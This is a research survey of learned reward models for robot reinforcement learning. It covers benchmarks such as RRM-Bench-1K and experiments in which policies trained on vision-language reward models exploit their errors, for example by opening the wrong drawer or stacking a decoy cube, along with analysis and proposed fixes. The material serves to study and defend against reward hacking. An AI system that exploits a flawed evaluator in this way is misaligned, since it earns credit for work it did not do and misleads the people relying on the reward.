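For a task with two stages, the penalty per step is 2 in the first stage and 1 in the second. Reaching the second stage therefore always lowers the penalty per step, whether the robot has completed the first stage or the model only predicts that it has.

### Results on a real robot

The researchers used this recipe on a robot arm at a cluttered table. They kept the pretrained policy π₀ fixed and trained a small network to choose the random noise from which π₀ generates its actions. This makes learning fast and limits any reward exploits to behaviour that π₀ can produce. Training took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. In the runs with RoboReward, its grades served as the progress reward, and a grade of 5 counted as success.

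| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference on the first task and 0.004 for the difference on the second. These p-values don't account for variation between training runs.

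The explanation offered for the first task is that RoboReward often gave the maximum grade when the robot moved an object other than the bowl, which ended the rollout early and reinforced the mistake. During training, RoboReward predicted success incorrectly 45 times and correctly 6 times, while Robometer made 18 correct success predictions and no false ones. On the second task, the robot's usual mistake was to drop the corn beside the pot, receive a grade of 5 and move on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

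These counts are direct evidence of a reward model giving high rewards to failures, which few studies provide, but they don't show that absolute grades caused the problem. Lee and colleagues used a VLM to check their training data, and their instructions to it list handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1. RoboReward's scale therefore covers this failure, but the model didn't apply that grade. Robometer avoided this error here, but Luo and colleagues found that training on its rewards also raised the rate of wrong-object failures.

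### How much is due to the comparisons

RoboReward also gives only five grades, while Robometer's estimates are continuous. This may not matter much, because Lee and colleagues found in simulation that policies learned about as fast from five levels of progress as from a continuous score, though they gave the reward only at the end of an attempt. The models differ more in how they detect success. Robometer has a separate output for success, with a threshold that its developers chose, whereas a single mistaken 5 from RoboReward both gives the full progress reward and ends the rollout. The robot experiments also used RoboReward at every step, although it had learned to grade whole attempts. The researchers chose the 4B version of RoboReward because it ranked attempts better in their tests, while Lee and colleagues had used the 8B version on their own robot.

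Training data is the one difference that the researchers tested separately. They trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data and measured Kendall's τ on the six sets of unseen videos:

| Reward model | Training data | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's | 0.55 |
| Robometer | Its own | 0.64 |

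With the same data, Robometer keeps about a third of its lead over the 4B model and half of its lead over the 8B model. The rest came with the larger dataset. Comparisons contributed to that part too, because they allowed the researchers to use many of the additional recordings.

Robometer's remaining lead of 0.05 over RoboReward 4B is also uneven across the six sets. RoboReward 4B ranked attempts better in four, and Robometer's higher average comes from the other two, both filmed with two-armed robots. RoboReward's five grades probably produce more ties, which lower τ when one attempt is better than the other. The researchers also ran RoboReward frame by frame again for this test, whereas its own test set uses whole attempts and five grades. On that set, the Robometer trained on the same data had an average error of 0.75, better than RoboReward 4B at 0.85 but worse than the 8B model at 0.67.

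## Tests on recorded robot videos

Recorded videos test a reward model more directly than a policy's success rate does, because no learning algorithm or control system affects the result. Every model judges the same attempts, and people can label what happened in each one. Researchers can then use the labels to check whether a model's judgements depend on the state of the task or on something that usually accompanies success, such as movement or elapsed time.

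Recorded videos can't show what a policy will learn to do when it is trained on the reward model being tested, because the policies in the videos were not trained on that model. An error that is rare in the test set can become common once a policy learns to repeat the behavior that triggers it. Good results on recordings are therefore only weak evidence that the model will work in training, although bad results are a clear warning.

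### Four contrasts in RRM-Bench-1K

The most detailed test of this kind is RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026 as part of their survey. It has 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. The videos come from a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks, so nobody staged the failures. Many show the same attempt as another video, either from a different camera or paired with a narrower instruction, so there are far fewer than 1,117 independent attempts.

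Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of the instruction. A program turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise. Four groups of videos separate success from the things that usually accompany it:

| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
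| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then sweeps the shelf off the table | Lower the score |
| Decisive view hidden | The camera faces a drawer front and misses the object going in | Report that the view is insufficient |

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

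### Setbacks in pairs and in sequences

The main test samples each video once per second and checks whether an evaluator gets the direction of change right. The task state changed in 17,381 of these one-second steps and fell in 1,702 of them. Recall is the share of these falls that an evaluator detects, and precision is the share of its reported falls that are real. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

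The general-purpose VLMs answered two kinds of query. A pair query showed two successive frames and required an answer of +1 or −1. A sequence query showed all the sampled frames in order and asked for a completion percentage for each, and the program calculated the changes from these percentages. The table compares both with four specialised models, each using a single camera view.

| Evaluator | Recall of falls | Precision | F1 |
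|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair query | 36% | 33% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence query | 24% | 74% | 0.37 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Robometer 4B | 26% | 18% | 0.21 |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 40% | 14% | 0.20 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% | 0.07 |

With pair queries, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 600 falls and raised about 1,250 false alarms. With sequence queries, it detected about 415 and raised about 150. All seven VLMs had higher recall with pairs and higher precision with sequences. Their average F1 was 0.26 with both query types, so neither was better overall at detecting setbacks.

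The errors would affect a policy differently. A pair query has only two possible answers, so a missed fall counts as progress and would earn +1 if the answer were used as the reward. In a sequence query, a VLM can give two frames the same percentage, which makes the change 0. VLMs did this in 16% to 61% of steps.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of relative versus absolute judgement, because the two queries also differ in how much of the video they show and which answers they allow. An earlier benchmark, from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It uses 2,244 intervals from 700 robot attempts, each labelled as rising or falling. With four older VLMs, precision on falls was 34% to 51% for pair queries and 79% to 87% for sequence queries, while recall was again lower for sequence queries.

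Their results for specialised models are mixed too. The comparison version of Wu and colleagues' Large Reward Models had an F1 of 0.34 on falls, against 0.26 for the progress version. Robo-Dopamine scored about the same whether it compared the current frame with the start of the attempt (0.61) or with the previous frame (0.59). But in cases that depended on earlier events, such as undoing a completed subtask, it recognised only 41% of falls when comparing with the start, whereas Robometer, which processes a sequence of frames, recognised 90%.

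These scores are higher than those in RRM-Bench-1K partly because *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* smoothed continuous outputs and ignored the steps nearest the boundaries of each interval, while Liang and colleagues did neither.

In RRM-Bench-1K, Robo-Dopamine, which compares states, and Robometer, which estimates progress, have almost the same F1. Robo-Dopamine's recall was 40%, but it reported a fall in about 30% of all steps, so random reports at the same rate would have caught about 30% of the falls. It was given only one camera view, repeated in all three camera slots, and a blank goal image. With the other cameras in their proper slots, its recall rose to 48% and its precision to 16%.

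RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to capture most one-second changes, and its output stayed the same in 73% of steps. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on annotated videos with failures and recoveries, had the highest F1 of the specialised models with a single view.

### Judging whole attempts

A model can detect setbacks poorly and still judge complete attempts well. Liang and colleagues ranked the attempts by each model's final score and kept the top tenth. All of the attempts selected with Robometer had fully completed the task, as had 93% of those selected with RoboReward and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward may therefore be useful for choosing training data even though it is a poor source of step-by-step reward.

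A model that ranks successes highly can still produce false positives. The researchers took 34 failed attempts from the first two contrasts and counted how many scored at least as high as the median successful attempt at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol with sequence queries, 9% for Robometer, and 56% for both Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, even though VLAC-Cut detected setbacks best among the specialised models.

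Robometer's 9% false-positive rate on recorded videos amounts to just three attempts. This low rate did not prevent wrong-object failures in the CriticHack experiments, where training a policy on Robometer's rewards made them more common.

### The elapsed-time control

The elapsed-time control in RRM-Bench-1K has the expected value-order correlation (VOC) of 1, higher than any evaluator's. Its F1 on falls is 0 because it never predicts one, and it can't rank attempts because every video ends with the same value.

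RoboReward comes close to this pattern, with a VOC of 0.81 and the lowest F1 on falls of any specialised model. The rank correlation between VOC and F1 on falls was only 0.38 across the specialised models, but 0.71 across the seven VLMs. VOC therefore has some use, but it can't replace a test with real setbacks.

This weakens any paper that uses VOC as its main evidence for a reward. A low VOC on smooth, successful videos counts against a progress estimator because its estimates are in the wrong order, but a high VOC doesn't show that the estimator would notice a failure. For example, TOPReward's higher VOC shows that it orders the frames of successful videos better than GVL does, but evidence that it is useful as a reward has to come from its other tests.

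Accuracy on the direction test can also be misleading. 90% of the changes are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" beat half of the 18 specialised models that had single-view results, as measured by the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests progress estimates on a successful video played forwards and then backwards. Its Cycle-VOC metric averages the estimates' correlation with rising progress in the first half and with falling progress in the second. Estimates that simply rise with time score 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for an average of 0. TOPReward with a 32-billion-parameter VLM had an ordinary VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of 0.25, so its estimates mostly kept rising as the video ran backwards.

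Robometer scored 0.89 on the same reversed-video test, but detected only about a quarter of the real setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K. Its training included rewound videos, which may explain the difference. Playing a video backwards exposes a model that bases its progress estimates on elapsed time, but passing the test doesn't show that a model will recognise a real setback, such as a dropped cup.

### Why a wrong placement looks like progress

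A dropped object is easy to see in the images because it leaves the gripper and often ends up further from its destination. When the robot puts an object in the wrong basket, the grasp, movement and release can look the same as in a success. Detecting this error requires checking the basket against the instruction.

RRM-Bench-1K has 704 falls in progress that follow a drop or failed release and 54 that follow a wrong placement. After a drop, every VLM reported a fall more often than it did overall, by 10 to 36 percentage points. After a wrong placement, the increase was at most 4 points. Some specialised models responded more often to wrong placements, but none detected more than half of them. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate to full progress as the robot released a product into the wrong basket.

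The labels may exaggerate this difference. The task-state score rises temporarily during an attempt and falls back if the attempt fails. An evaluator that detected early that the robot was heading for the wrong basket would not have raised its estimate, so it would have no reason to lower it at the release, but the unchanged estimate would still count as a miss.

*RoboValue* provides a more direct test by keeping a successful video fixed and changing the instruction. A correct evaluator should assign more progress under the original instruction than under the altered one. Robometer did so in 54% of cases when only the object changed, barely better than guessing, and in 85% when the action changed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61% for objects and 94% for actions. These results suggest that a robot could exploit such rewards by performing the task on the wrong object.

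Robo-Dopamine's comparisons did not solve this problem. When the object named in the instruction was changed, the larger preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 estimated more progress for the original instruction in only 9% of cases and the same progress for both instructions in 72%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates depend heavily on the demonstration it receives, which stayed the same when the instruction changed.

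Lost achievements were easier to detect than wrong placements. Robometer detected 55% of the 66 falls in this group, the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model detected 68%, and VLAC-Cut detected 15%. All 66 come from seven attempts, so the exact percentages mean little. In the shelf example, the estimates of five of the nine evaluators dropped to almost 0, but VLAC-Cut's final estimate was higher than before the shelf fell.

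### When the camera misses the outcome

Liang and colleagues labelled 715 videos as showing enough to judge the task, 374 as showing part of the evidence and 28 as showing too little. Of 26 evaluators, 24 did worse with reduced views than with sufficient views of the same attempts.

None of the evaluators had a way to report that the view was insufficient. The pair prompt requires an answer of +1 or −1 even if the images are ambiguous, the sequence prompt requires a number for every frame, and the specialised models always return a score. The experiment therefore shows a fault in how researchers query these models. It doesn't test whether a VLM could recognise an insufficient view if the prompt allowed that answer.

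On 22 views with no evidence about the task, six of the seven VLMs reported progress in 55% to 99% of steps when given pair queries. With sequence queries, the VLMs' estimates stayed nearly constant, rising in at most 7% of steps. A constant estimate is reasonable for an uninformative view, but the benchmark counts it as an error whenever the hidden task state changes.

A policy that receives +1 for every reported improvement could earn reward by keeping the object out of view. If the reward were instead the change in estimated progress, a nearly constant estimate would give the policy almost no reward for doing this.

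Extra camera views help at least some models. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, giving GPT-6.1 Sol all the views in its pair queries raised its F1 on falls from 0.35 to 0.51. For specialised models that accept several cameras, changing which view came first altered the predicted direction more often than repeating the same query did.

### Errors followed by recovery

When a robot drops an object and picks it up again, a useful reward should fall and then recover. *RoboValue* checks this with 35 tasks and 2,792 test recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. Some recordings form matched sets that begin with the same kind of error. The robot then corrects the error, tries to correct it and fails, or carries on without correcting it.

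An evaluator passes a recording only if its progress estimates move in the right direction at every stage. The estimates should fall during the error and must not rise while the robot ignores it. They should rise during a correction, then keep rising if the correction worked or fall if it didn't. An evaluator that guessed each direction independently would pass about 17% of recordings on average.

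The larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model had the highest pass rate, 39%, after receiving one demonstration of each task. Without a demonstration, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33%, Robometer 25% and RoboReward 3%. Several models raised their estimates during a correction more reliably than they lowered them after the correction failed, so they detected the attempt better than its result. An evaluator also fails the test if it waits for the outcome before raising its estimate, though waiting might be safer for a reward.

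A second benchmark from October 2026 labels errors frame by frame. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Of these, 263 contain mistakes such as empty grasps and drops, and all end in success.

Each stage of a task has a fixed share of the total progress. The target rises evenly within a stage, falls during a marked error and then rises again towards the end of the stage. It can't fall faster than it was rising before the error. If progress was rising by 0.01 per frame and had reached 0.5, an error lasting 20 frames would lower it to 0.3. People's labels determine that the target falls, but this rule sets the size of the fall without measuring how much work the robot lost.

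The researchers' progress estimator, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. Suppose an image is equally likely to show 20% or 80% progress. The average, 50%, would match neither possibility, so REMORA chooses the probability peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median of the same predictions. SARM, an older estimator trained on the same targets, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the frames slightly better.

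The results provide less evidence about setbacks than the dataset could. In the test set, only 25 of the 120 bottle recordings and one of the 196 parcel recordings contain a mistake, and the reported measures average over all frames, most of which show normal progress. Wang and colleagues did avoid the usual problem with VOC, where a correct drop in estimated progress lowers the score, by comparing estimates with the error-aware targets instead of elapsed time.

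### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Researchers collect most robot datasets to teach robots by imitation, so the datasets contain few failures. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that this lack of failures makes reward models too optimistic, and that researchers should deliberately collect and release data on failed, clumsy and unsafe behaviour.

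One test used ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine on real robot videos from RoboArena, where people had scored attempts by different policies at the same tasks. Each model's rewards were added up over an attempt, and accuracy was how often the totals put a pair of attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give 50%. The models' accuracy was 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

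In one example, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards. In another, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate. Progress estimators can easily miss such failures because the task does advance, but in a way that a person would reject.

The accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers added up the progress estimates. Suppose a failed attempt rises evenly to 80% progress in five steps and stays there for five more, while a successful one rises evenly to 100% in ten. Even with perfect estimates, the failure gets the higher total, 6.4 compared with 5.5. Some of the disagreement with people may therefore come from adding up progress levels rather than from the estimates themselves.

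To test their remedy, Tian and colleagues added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for every moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. These gains show that GVL can use task-specific failures, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so a general collection might not help as much on new tasks.

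The paper answers several objections. The accidents and mistakes that VLMs have already seen on the internet rarely show which robot behaviour people would reject. Cameras miss forces and touch, but people judged these videos without that information too. Better uncertainty estimates might make models more cautious, but a model's false positives are very hard to calibrate without examples of failure. Written rules could replace some learned rewards, though they have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

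Later results support part of the argument. Training with marked setbacks improved Event2Reward, and VLAC-Cut, which was trained on failures and recoveries, was the best of the specialised models at detecting falls in RRM-Bench-1K. But VLAC-Cut also gave half of the selected failures a success-level score, so failure data alone does not guarantee that a model checks the instruction. A dataset of past failures can also miss those that a new policy produces during training. To address this, Tian and colleagues propose a cycle in which failures from deployed robots improve simulators, the simulators generate further failures, and researchers use these to recalibrate the reward model before the next deployment.

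## What happens when a policy is trained against these rewards

To test whether a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, researchers have to train the policy on the model's rewards, measure its behavior independently of the model, and train a second policy on a reward known to be correct. Luo and colleagues did all three for the drawer task.

### More success and more wrong drawers

In the simulated scene, the upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator's record of the drawers determines the outcome, while the reward model receives only camera images.

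The robot used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements over several denoising steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had not previously been trained on a learned reward. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Each training run then lasted 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. At the end of each rollout, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its predicted probability of success became the reward. Robometer did not change during training. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open.

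| Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures. The gap to the control was 9.2 points (p = 0.008), and 8.3 points (p = 0.0002) with three more runs per reward. Changing the 20 mm threshold to any value from 5 to 40 mm gave a similar gap.

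The recipe gives a reward of progress minus 1 at every step and stops when Robometer predicts success. Luo and colleagues gave the total as a single reward at the end and let every rollout run its full length, so they tested the recipe's incentives but not its exact procedure. In a related set of drawer rollouts, Robometer predicted success in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also predicted success earlier for the wrong drawer, after an average of 236 steps compared with 295 for the right one, so a policy that chooses the wrong drawer would receive fewer step penalties.

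The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced rollouts that had failed in other ways. In a second study, which began with a policy already partly trained on learned rewards, 189 of these other failures became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The success rate rose steadily, so tracking it alone would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

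The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a real arm with a chest of the same dimensions. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer's reward but only to 10.0% with the simulator's measurement. The size of that gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer's reward and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

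### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common way to measure accuracy is to pair every success with every failure and count how often the success scores higher. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer ranked 85% of these pairs correctly. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it ranked only 54% correctly, barely better than guessing.

Wrong drawers made up just 17% of the failures. In the other 83%, the robot usually achieved little, and Robometer ranked the success higher in 91% of pairs. The overall figure is the weighted average:

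0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Luo and colleagues then rescored recorded rollouts with different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", it scored every type of rollout close to 0. Robometer therefore responded to the action in the instruction but not to which drawer it named. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer rollouts higher when the instruction named the top drawer.

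### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training under a penalty. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the initial policy, π is the trained one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained policy's distribution of rollouts has moved from the initial one. The temperature β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation.

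At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be equal for every rollout τ, where r(τ) is the rollout's reward. Solving for π gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

Training multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by its exponentiated reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all rollouts.

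Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all rollouts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As an approximation, treat these averages as constant scores and set β to 0.3:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/0.3) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.64 | 8.4 | 1.45 | 38% |
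| Wrong drawer | 0.141 | 0.61 | 7.6 | 1.08 | 28% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 33% |

Both successes and wrong drawers roughly double, at the expense of the other failures. The same calculation at other temperatures shows when the small lead of success over the wrong drawer starts to matter:

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
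| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Wrong-drawer failures become less common only after the other failures have almost disappeared. They fall below their initial 14% when β is less than about 0.02.

Strong optimisation is riskier than the table suggests, because real scores vary within each outcome and strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the very highest scores. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. In a simpler experiment, the diffusion policy stayed unchanged, and training could only choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

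The formula only approximates the main experiments, where the algorithm limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues therefore chose β to match the rise in reward they had measured. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points, against a measured 10.0 over eight runs, and that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, against a measured 10.2. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that the initial policy never produced, which may explain part of the difference.

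### What this means for comparisons

Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, and a VLM always ranks opening that drawer above opening the upper one, and opening the upper one above moving nothing. It would score perfectly on the accuracy test because it ranks every success above every failure. A policy trained on its preferences could still learn to open the upper drawer more often.

If success has a utility of 1, no movement has a utility of 0, the wrong drawer has a utility of u, and all other failures count as no movement, the starting policy's average utility is 0.172 + 0.141u. The wrong drawer's utility is above this average when u is above 0.20. Even error-free comparisons provide only the ranking, which allows any value of u between 0 and 1.

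A less reliable judge can be worse. Suppose a judge prefers successes to wrong-drawer attempts in 54% of comparisons and to other failures in 91%, the rates implied by Robometer's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, success then has a utility 0.16 higher than the wrong drawer and about 2.3 higher than the other failures. The wrong drawer's utility is therefore far above average, so weak optimisation would again make it more common.

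Comparisons would keep the policy from learning to open the wrong drawer if the VLM rated that outcome about as low as no movement. Ranking success highest helps mainly under strong optimisation, or once successes are common enough to raise the average utility above that of opening the wrong drawer.

### Three stacking layouts

The explanation came after the drawer result, so predicting new results was a stronger test of it. For this test, Luo and colleagues used a task in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The initial policy chose between the cubes mostly by position, and colour had little effect.

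If the policy shifts towards the second position, it will more often stack whichever cube is there and less often stack the other, so the relevant comparison is then between stacks of the decoy and stacks of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, even when the cube there was a decoy of almost the same red as the target.

| Layout | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
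|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two layouts without an increase, task success rose to 88% and 84%. The blue decoy helped because Robometer gave low scores to stacks that included it. The policy chose the same position with either decoy, so the episodes with the blue cube taught it to choose the target's position in the other episodes too.

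These results also show that applying the rule requires judgement. In the second layout, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 and the average over all rollouts was 0.34. Someone comparing only those two numbers would have predicted an increase. To predict the result correctly, they would also have needed to know that the policy chose by position.

### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs only rollouts from the initial policy, so it can serve as a test before any training:

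1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, though they made two of the predictions after training. It needed 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label the videos. On the real robot's videos, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its trials, so the check would have rejected the reward there too.

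The check can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces or that nobody thought to label. Nine studies on two tasks are also a small sample, and every study that showed an increase involved the same kind of failure.

Some obvious remedies didn't work. Stopping training earlier only reduced the problem, because wrong-object failures had already begun to rise by the first checkpoint. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. However, a small classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts raised success by 15.8 points in six runs from the second starting policy, without increasing wrong-object failures. Three quarters of the classifier's training examples came from policies produced during earlier development, including some that had trained on learned rewards.

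### Putting the other objects back

A second repair needs no outcome labels. After each rollout, the program restores the simulator state for each of the eight reward frames and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer in its starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

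On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes stayed at about 0.61. The overall average was 0.27, so the reward passed the check. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking layout where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to 0%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and success rates were about the same.

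Two controls show that resetting the objects made the difference. When Luo and colleagues rendered the images again without resetting anything, wrong-object failures still increased. When they gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, drawer successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Almost every successful rollout had nudged another drawer, so this rule withheld reward from successes too.

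The method requires a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. The program also needs to know which objects the instruction names. Resetting the other objects hides any damage to them, so a robot that knocked over a vase while opening the drawer would lose no reward for it. The reset also doesn't correct errors about the named object, such as mistaking a nearly open drawer for an open one.

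### Progress estimates as the only reward

Luo and colleagues started with policies that could already do part of the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random behaviour, with no demonstrations or success signal. The only reward came from an 8-billion-parameter VLM, also called SOLE-R1, which writes a short explanation of what has changed and then estimates progress as a percentage. It receives the first frame, recent frames and its own previous estimate.

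The policy's reward at each step is the current estimate, scaled and clipped, so it depends on the level of the estimate rather than its increase. The researchers also tried potential-based shaping but found the plain estimate sufficient. Their tests counted a trial as a success if the robot reached the goal at any moment, so the success rates don't show whether it then undid its work.

Across 40 tasks, mostly in simulation, policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24. With rewards from OpenAI's GPT-5, policies reached that rate on seven tasks, and with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND rarely worked when the policy started from random behaviour, except on a few MetaWorld tasks.

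Schroeder and colleagues also compared the policies' perceived and true success. They measured perceived success by averaging the highest progress estimate from each rollout, and true success by averaging the highest real reward from each. Many policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini had high perceived success and almost no true success, which is direct evidence of exploitation. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, both values were more often low, so the reward gave the policy too little guidance but did not falsely indicate success. A single false peak is enough to raise perceived success, so this measure may overstate how much false reward a policy collected over a whole rollout.

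The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Mistook a promising position for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
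| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 rollouts were split across all the methods, so each percentage is based on few rollouts. Typical errors included mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp.

GPT-5 and Gemini received the previous image next to the current one and were prompted to reason about the current step relative to the previous one. This did not prevent exploitation, but the result is only indirect evidence about signed comparisons because the VLMs still had to give a progress percentage. The prompt also included their last estimate, which may have helped an early mistake persist.

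Differences in inputs and training make it hard to say why SOLE-R1 resisted exploitation better, but an ablation suggests that its training data helped. The data normally included simulated attempts in which random actions had disrupted a demonstration. When Schroeder and colleagues removed these attempts and kept only successful videos and reversed versions of them, exploitation increased substantially. Reversed videos show lost progress, but they don't show a gripper that hovers near a handle without ever pulling it. Removing the written explanations made the reward flatter and noisier but not much easier to exploit.

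### Frozen judges and changing policies

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the consistency of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. A scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, such as the release height, moved a simulated arm to stack a cube or place it in a tray. After each round of 100 attempts, the program kept those that the judge, a VLM, had accepted as successes and fitted the settings to them.

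In a control version, the program shuffled the VLM's verdicts among the real successes and, separately, among the real failures. This kept the number of correct and false acceptances in each round the same but broke the link between a mistake and what the image showed. In one tray setting, the arm trained with the VLM's own verdicts left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of final attempts and succeeded in 75.8%. With the shuffled verdicts, those figures were 1.2% and 92.8%. The original verdicts left clearly more of the targeted failures in four of eight settings, and the results for the other four were less certain. Consistent mistakes can do more harm than the same number of random ones, though not always.

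In an earlier version of the experiment, asking the VLM to confirm each success from a second camera raised the success rate in the same tray setting from 75.6% to 94.0%. A stricter acceptance threshold was less dependable. In one stacking setting, it reduced the success rate from 91.4% to 72.8% because it discarded many good attempts.

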